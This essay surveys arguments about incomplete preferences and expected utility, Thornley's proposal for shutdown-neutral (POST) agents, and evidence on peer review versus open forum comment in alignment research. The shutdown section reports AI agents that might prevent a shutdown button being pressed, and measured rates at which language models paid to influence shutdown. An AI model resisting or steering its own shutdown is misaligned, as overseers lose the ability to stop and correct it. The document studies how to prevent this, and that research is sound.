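By then Wentworth had decided that his own example was wrong. He and David Lorell explain in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that Nate Soares had persuaded him more than a year earlier. They wrote up the argument after Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences for AI safety.

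They imagine a committee of two, named after themselves, with these utilities:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1. David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. If those are the only swaps on offer, the committee stays with mushroom. It loses nothing it had, but it misses out on pepperoni, which both members would prefer.

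Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The committee would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so its preferences would be complete. David loses by this if swaps from anchovy to pepperoni are much more common than swaps from mushroom to anchovy. So the contract selects at random which vetoes lapse, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged.

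Suppose that without a contract the committee would end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 40%. A contract that shifts 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni raises David's average utility from 1.8 to 1.9 and John's from 2.2 to 2.3.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank a third option, C, against either. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function fits the agent's preferences. The 2019 committee had no such options, so its preferences fit a utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 each to pepperoni and mushroom, and 2 to both toppings together. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to rewrite itself until it maximises utility.

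They listed several weaknesses in the argument. In it, the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign a contract. If the two members expect different offers, there may be no contract they both want. The value of a pizza may also change as the members learn what they can trade it for. They would then have to commit to a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

### Petersen's choice rule

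Two months later, Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, showed that an agent can avoid the committee's loss without completing its preferences. He argued that the committee loses because, when it trades, it looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it is offered something it prefers.

Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead. It discards every plan that it likes less than another available plan, and chooses freely among the rest. It can't later return to a discarded plan. Petersen called this rule Dynamic Strong Maximality and adapted it from a rule in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

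The difference is clear when the agent starts with A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for a third item. A⁺ is the egg with two dollars.

| Third item | Plan that Petersen's agent discards | What it may end up with | What a veto committee ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁻ | Finish with A⁻ | A or B | A |
| A⁺ | Keep A | B or A⁺ | A |

Petersen proved that this rule keeps an agent whose preferences contain no cycles from following any plan that is strictly worse than another available plan. He also proved versions for plans whose results depend on chance. These results refute Wentworth and Lorell's general conclusion that an agent with an undominated strategy must maximise utility. An agent that trades as their committee does would still gain from a contract, but it could also adopt a better rule for choosing.

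One commenter asked why anyone should bother with incomplete preferences if a utility function could always explain the agent's choices afterwards. Petersen replied with an example in which an agent choosing between A, A⁺ and B sometimes takes A⁺ and sometimes B. A utility function could explain this by giving A⁺ and B equal utility. But it would then rank a sweetened album, B⁺, above A⁺, and wrongly predict that the agent never takes A⁺ when B⁺ is available.

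Petersen also worried that an agent's past choices might gradually commit it to behaving as if its preferences were complete. He argued that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices lie ahead, because it was free to pick any acceptable plan at the beginning. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. He also proved that an agent facing choices it hadn't imagined never loses all its freedom. If its options divide into groups, and it can compare options within a group but not between groups, there will always be at least as many options between which it can choose arbitrarily as there are groups, however many choices it faces. These results didn't cover unforeseen choices that also involve chance.

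Wentworth replied that the plans the agent could have picked at the start don't matter for shutdown. As he understood the rule, an agent might arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then prevent anyone from pressing it. Petersen answered that his rule was never meant to ensure safe shutdown on its own, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal would stop the agent from interfering. But he admitted he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all the conditions would behave. So his theorem settles whether such an agent can avoid dominated plans, but not whether it would let people shut it down.

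### Making an AI neutral about when it stops

Thornley wanted incomplete preferences because of a theorem he published in a journal in 2024. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He showed that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proposed training agents that have no preference either way.

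He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length. POST requires incomplete preferences. If the agent prefers a long run that scores 9 to a long run that scores 7, it can't also be indifferent between a short run that scores 5 and each of those long runs.

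Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, a POST agent will be neutral, which means that it won't pay to change the chances of running for longer or shorter. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later paper on training such agents, includes this example. An AI writing a legal brief has these prospects:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
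| Do nothing | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend effort on delaying shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score makes the effort. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each shutdown time, finds that the effort lowers its score by two points in both cases, and does nothing.

The first experiments appeared on the forums in July 2024. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) published them and the training method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. The paper cites forum work by Thornley and Petersen alongside journal articles. The training method gives an agent a smaller reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while still doing as well as it can at each length. The agents were very simple and collected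 coins on a small grid.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks that play the same kind of game, and to language models. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often, ordinary game-playing agents scored 0 and specially trained ones about 0.75. The latter also collected 11% or 17% more of the coins available for a given length, depending on the training algorithm. The team had not expected this, and suspects that choosing randomly kept the agents from fitting the training games too closely.

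Cullen and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that the training roughly halved the language models' average probability of paying to influence shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. On 7 October 2026, they announced in a note on their forum post that the order of the options had partly produced some of the earlier results. They had repeated the experiments with larger models, randomised the order of the options, and let the models reason before answering. The table gives the share of answers in which each model paid to influence shutdown. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

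| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, POST training | Low-gain test, ordinary training | Low-gain test, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training affected all four models, and it didn't just make their answers more random. They still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so raised the score for at least one of the two shutdown times and lowered it for neither. But on the main test, every model still accepted a lower score to influence shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more, which a neutral agent would never do. The models had trained only on choices whose results were certain, so they had to generalise to choices about probabilities.

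In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a POST agent sacrifices too much performance. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, a POST agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The POST agent would still score perfectly on the usefulness measure in these experiments, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in the everyday sense too, but the team hasn't yet tested this.

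Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that an agent cares only about results, and not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent with some concern for what people want would care about disobeying a request to shut down, and would take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. Thornley had argued that such an aversion would be difficult to train. Thorstad replies that designers need to train it separately only if the agent would otherwise be willing to ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe, which nobody has established. His objection concerns whether AI needs POST and leaves open whether a POST agent is possible.

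One reader of the forum post asked whether a POST agent might build other agents that weren't neutral. The reply was that POST alone doesn't rule this out if building them would help the agent no matter when it was shut down. But the easiest agents to build would be exact copies, which would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide any others.

### The claim with its assumptions stated

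In their 2023 exchange, Thornley and Shah agreed on a version of the original claim that is a theorem. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, its choices are consistent with maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities. If its preferences are incomplete, the threat of exploitation still gives it reason to avoid circular preferences, but not to acquire a utility function.

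People who expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility therefore need a separate reason to think its preferences will be complete. Wentworth and Lorell offer one that applies to some agents. Completing an agent's preferences may be an improvement if the agent trades as their committee does and can rewrite itself, or if a training process selects its preferences for good results. But an agent that already follows Petersen's rule can't get a strictly better plan by completing its preferences. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but that they don't come from theorems about exploitation.

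Wentworth has since made more limited claims. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (johnswentworth, 2024), he noted "a lot of confusion" about what these theorems imply, and discussed only some simple kinds of coherence in a deliberately simple setting.

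## What is known about finding errors by peer review and by open comment

The gap Thornley found in the argument for expected utility had gone uncorrected for over a decade, in both papers and forum posts, so referees and forum readers can both miss an error for a long time. Researchers have planted errors in manuscripts to measure how often referees miss them. There is much less evidence about open comment, and the case for it is mainly theoretical.

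### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Nobody noticed more than five, and 16% noticed none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

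Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*. Each reviewer received three papers with nine major and five minor errors in each. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly.

| Paper | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
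| Godlee et al. | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These averages may understate how many errors reviewers can find, because some may stop looking once they have reason to reject a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the journal's reviewers recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable, and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted fuller comments for the authors. But stopping early can't explain the whole result. In the larger test, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that the trial had assigned its patients in a biased way, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

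A group of reviewers will find more errors than one reviewer, but how many more depends on whether they notice different errors. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers have a 66% chance of finding it between them, and ten have a 97% chance. But if half the errors are easy, with a 60% chance of detection, and nobody in the group can see the other half, the average reviewer still finds 30% of the errors, while ten or even a hundred reviewers together find only half.

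*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) notes that field experiments on peer review are still fairly rare. Medicine also differs from decision theory in relevant ways. A reviewer of a clinical trial has to trust the authors about what happened to the patients, while a reader of a proof could in principle check every line. In philosophy, people often disagree about whether something is an error, so an experimenter could not plant a recommendation to take the box with the bomb in a paper and count how many referees caught it. An experimenter could plant an invalid inference or a misstated theorem, though, and the medical results are a good reason not to assume that most referees would notice.

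### Mathematics and philosophy

Errors in published proofs can last for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument, based on a counterexample, that it could not be true. Simpson hadn't found the faulty step in their proof, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in their proof or in his argument. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013.

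Open discussion doesn't always settle such disputes either. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that he said proved a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Other mathematicians discussed possible flaws on blogs and in their own papers. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) cites this as a case where open discussion worked well, and the discussion did draw experts into a very long and difficult text. A journal nevertheless accepted the work in 2020.

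Philosophy journals are selective and can be slow. Schwarz put the acceptance rate of the leading ones below 5%, whereas NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 24.5% of 21,575 submissions in 2025. Arvan and colleagues posted a draft of their article in 2019, but the journal didn't accept it until January 2022 or publish it online until April 2025. That is only one article, but over the same six years Demski posted both versions of his betting argument and his answer to Troll Bridge, and received objections to all three.

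Referees often disagree about which papers are good, which makes a low acceptance rate harder to defend. In one study of a medical journal, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In a 1982 study, researchers resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had already published them. Nine passed the editors' initial screening, and the journals rejected eight of these without recognising them.

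### The case for publishing first

Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, want to abolish review before publication, partly because agreement between reviewers is low. Under their proposal, researchers would put work online as soon as they thought it was ready. Anyone could comment, authors could post revised versions, and journals would later select the best of the work already public. Heesen and Bright judge this arrangement only by how efficiently it would produce knowledge. They argue that, on present evidence, it would be better in some respects and no worse in the others.

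If scientists published papers without peer review beforehand, other researchers could use results sooner, and scientists could decide for themselves how much time to spend on reviewing. Heesen and Bright don't think much would be lost. Referees rarely detect fraud, and articles in prestigious journals don't appear to be more methodologically sound than others. Prestigious journals also retract more articles, though perhaps partly because more people examine them.

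Heesen and Bright admit two difficulties. Journalists and officials use peer review as a guarantee when they can't judge a paper themselves. And without anonymous review, readers might pay even more attention to people who are already famous, though Heesen and Bright know of no evidence on whether open publication would make this worse. Darrell Rowbottom argues in his reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, that they overlook the cost of changing the system and some of the ways review before publication can prevent bias.

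Heesen and Bright propose that researchers publish without prior review, and they expect journals to select from the published work afterward. Members of the Alignment Forum already post without review, but for most of the forum's history no journal selected from its work on decision theory.

Arvan and colleagues add a mathematical argument that larger groups of reviewers judge better. It starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on whether a claim is true, each member is more likely than not to be right, and the votes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a group of 100 reaches the wrong verdict about 38% of the time and ties about 8% of the time. For a group of 100,000, the probability of a wrong verdict is about one in ten billion.

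With realistic numbers, a majority vote is only slightly more accurate than a single reviewer. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five 68.3%. If each is right only 40% of the time, going from three reviewers to five lowers the majority's accuracy from 35.2% to 31.7%. Arvan and colleagues prove similar results for reviewers who give scores or weigh several features of an article.

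### Whether a small forum meets the conditions

The argument requires reviewers to share a standard of quality, to be better than chance at applying it, and to judge independently. Arvan and colleagues point out that conventional peer review also relies on the first two conditions. Forum readers do share a standard for some questions, such as whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement. Far fewer people outside the forum share their standard for whether an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. A large majority on LessWrong is then evidence of what LessWrong's readers think, and many academic decision theorists would vote the other way.

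Competence is hard to measure when most voters give no reasons. Even people evaluating criticism can be misled by its appearance. At NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), Nihar Shah described an experiment in which researchers padded reviews with useless text. Evaluators rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals 3.73.

Independence is the condition that a small forum is least likely to meet. Many of the people in these debates worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or attended its workshops, and learned the subject partly from Yudkowsky's and Dai's posts. They use the same terms and examples, and can usually see a post's score and comments before they vote. The effect on an average score is easy to calculate. If each score has variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n scores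 is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When ρ is 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, so the average keeps getting more accurate as more people vote. When ρ is 0.2, the variance never falls below σ²/5, so a thousand voters are no better than five independent ones.

Arvan and colleagues reply that reviewers can influence one another and still add enough judgement of their own for the theorem to apply. They cite studies in which researchers tried to predict whether experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where participants could see what others thought, did at least as well as private surveys. This gives their reply some support, but the participants were forecasting results that someone would later check. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in a review of jury theorems listed on PhilArchive, see a basic tension between independence and competence. People often become competent by learning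 from the same evidence and teachers, which also makes them likely to make the same mistakes.

*Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) gives a counterexample to the jury argument. In its model, established researchers favour work that agrees with their own, and the probability that a truly revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the number of reviewers grows. Adding reviewers makes this shared bias decisive, whereas Arvan and colleagues had assumed that biases point in different directions and so cancel out.

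They suggest showing experts' average score beside everyone's, so that readers could treat a large gap as a sign of manipulation or groupthink. LessWrong does something similar, giving Alignment Forum posts a separate score from that forum's members. But many of those members belong to the same circle as LessWrong's most active voters, so close agreement between the two scores is weak evidence.

All these theorems concern votes or average scores, but only one person needs to find a counterexample. If each of fifty independent readers has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will notice it, although a majority vote among them would almost certainly approve the post. Once someone has explained the flaw, the others only have to check the explanation, which is easier than finding the flaw themselves. This is a better argument for open comment than the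 jury theorem, at least for claims that a counterexample can refute. The argument still assumes that readers read closely and notice different things.

### Attempts to add review to forum research

LessWrong has held an annual review since December 2019. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them, and vote on which have lasting value. The delay gives critics time to find problems and lets readers judge whether a post has proved useful. But a post needs nominations to get far in the process, so the review may not correct a mistaken post that people have stopped recommending.

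In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried writing detailed reviews of Alignment Forum posts, including Demski's *Learning Normativity*. They reviewed too few posts to estimate how many errors such reviews would find.

ILIAD, a 2024 conference on the mathematics of AI alignment with about 120 participants, tried peer review, a more conventional method. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, report that the organisers published nine papers but took more than eight months to do it. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, and people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers were satisfied with the quality of the papers. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough.

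The organisers of the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, paid for reviews. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, with another $100 for a reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. This came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers had feared that authors and reviewers would argue over the summaries, but very few did.

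Some of the same people then founded the Alignment Journal. They thought that work appears quickly on forums but gets very uneven feedback, and that only the most popular work gets deep expert review. Under their draft pay scale, reviewers would get $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the public summary. A reviewer could earn $600 for a standard report on a 20-page paper within three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent report within two weeks if they also wrote the summary. Researchers can volunteer to review a paper that interests them, as they would on a forum, but an editor decides whether to accept them.

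The discussion between authors and reviewers stays private, which may make it franker. But readers would not see exchanges like the public one under Demski's betting argument, where Mennen objected and Demski partly conceded. The summary is supposed to preserve the important points. An author who can't agree on its wording with the reviewers and editors can withdraw the paper.

The Alignment Journal's scope, published in 2026, fits the work in these cases unusually well. The journal lists decision theory among its topics and invites counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. It will consider conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong". Conitzer and Christiano, who both contributed to the betting argument against causal decision theory (CDT), are on its advisory board. Its editors first invited selected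 authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

A reader commenting on MacKinlay and Riedel's *An Alignment Journal coming soon* (2026) asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, and later named Yudkowsky's report on timeless decision theory (TDT) as a paper worth submitting. One of the organisers answered that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards, because seeming even slightly soft could damage it, but that a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless. The journal's later scope includes moral philosophy but excludes essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

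The Unjournal (2026), which arranges public evaluations of research, has also considered moving further into AI safety. In April 2026 it asked its team whether to evaluate a widely discussed forum post on how well reinforcement learning scales. The post would then get expert review without its author having to turn it into a journal article.

### Newcomb's problem at a machine learning conference

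Some of these ideas had already appeared at a refereed conference. In 2021, NeurIPS published *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. They asked what an ordinary learning algorithm would do if its rewards could depend on its policy as well as its actions.

The agents they studied learn the value of each act from the rewards they received when they took it. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and takes one box with probability p. The predictor samples a choice from the agent's policy, so she fills the box with probability p, independently of what the agent then does. The average rewards are:

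- for taking one box, p × $1,000,000;
- for taking both boxes, p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Whatever p is, the agent's experience favours taking both boxes. So it learns to take both and ends up with $1,000 each time, although an agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000.

Bell and his co-authors proved that agents of this kind can't settle on a policy unless it is ratifiable, meaning that every act in it is the best available to an agent that follows the policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable here, because an agent with that policy would gain $1,000 by taking both. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the agents can't learn an optimal policy. In other environments a ratifiable policy exists, but the agents normally fail to settle on it and keep changing their behaviour.

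Referees could assess these theorems without deciding whether one-boxing is rational. The forum debates had usually been about what an agent ought to do, which is much harder to turn into a result that a machine learning conference will accept. Because the theorems leave that question out, a designer can't learn from them which policy to want.

### AI systems and proof checkers

AI systems can now do some of a referee's work. Shah and his colleagues tested GPT-4, an early one, on three versions of a machine learning paper, each with a major error in one of its main claims. GPT-4 found one error consistently, found another only sometimes and with prompting, and missed the third. It also found about half the errors planted in a separate set of short papers written for the test. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these results are best read as a minimum.

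Conferences have also tested AI as an assistant to human reviewers. In a randomised trial at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025, a language model commented on reviews that were vague, mistaken or unprofessional. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, but acceptance rates didn't change significantly. The trial measured the quality of reviews, not how many errors reviewers found in papers. NeurIPS (2026) designed a trial in which reviewers work unaided on some papers and can question a language model about others.

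The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, and its organisers want software to flag errors that can be checked. They have considered giving reviewers a report from a specialised service, which costs $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. A forum author could buy the same check before posting. Such a check might well have caught two earlier errors: a payoff in the comments on drnickbone's problems that left out $1,000, and an error rate that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have got wrong by a factor of ten.

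Computers can also search for counterexamples when the problem is small enough. For example, a program could test the claim that Dai's first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) always finds the best policy when an agent makes the same choice twice. Two acts give four combinations, and if each combination pays a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, there are 14,641 possible games. The program could try them all, including the game with the red and green buttons, with various beliefs about the other choice. This search is harder to set up for Drescher's problems, because someone must first specify which computations depend on the agent's choice.

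A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions by fixed rules. Voevodsky turned to such programs partly because of his own experience with errors. Proof checkers suit work on agents that search for proofs, where a small confusion between what is true and what is provable can ruin an argument. In 2016, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benja Fallenstein published a version of Löb's theorem that the proof checker Agda had verified, and applied it to programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. A checker would have required gRR to justify the disputed second line of the 2012 proof about the five-and-ten problem.

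But a proof checker only verifies the statement someone gives it. It could confirm that PA proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0" in Eisenstat's counterexample. The people at the workshop wanted to know whether getting 0 was a legitimate consequence of taking act 1, and they had no definition of "legitimate consequence" to give the checker. A checker could also verify every step of the Löbian proof in Troll Bridge, but Demski and his commenters would still disagree about whether the agent should cross.
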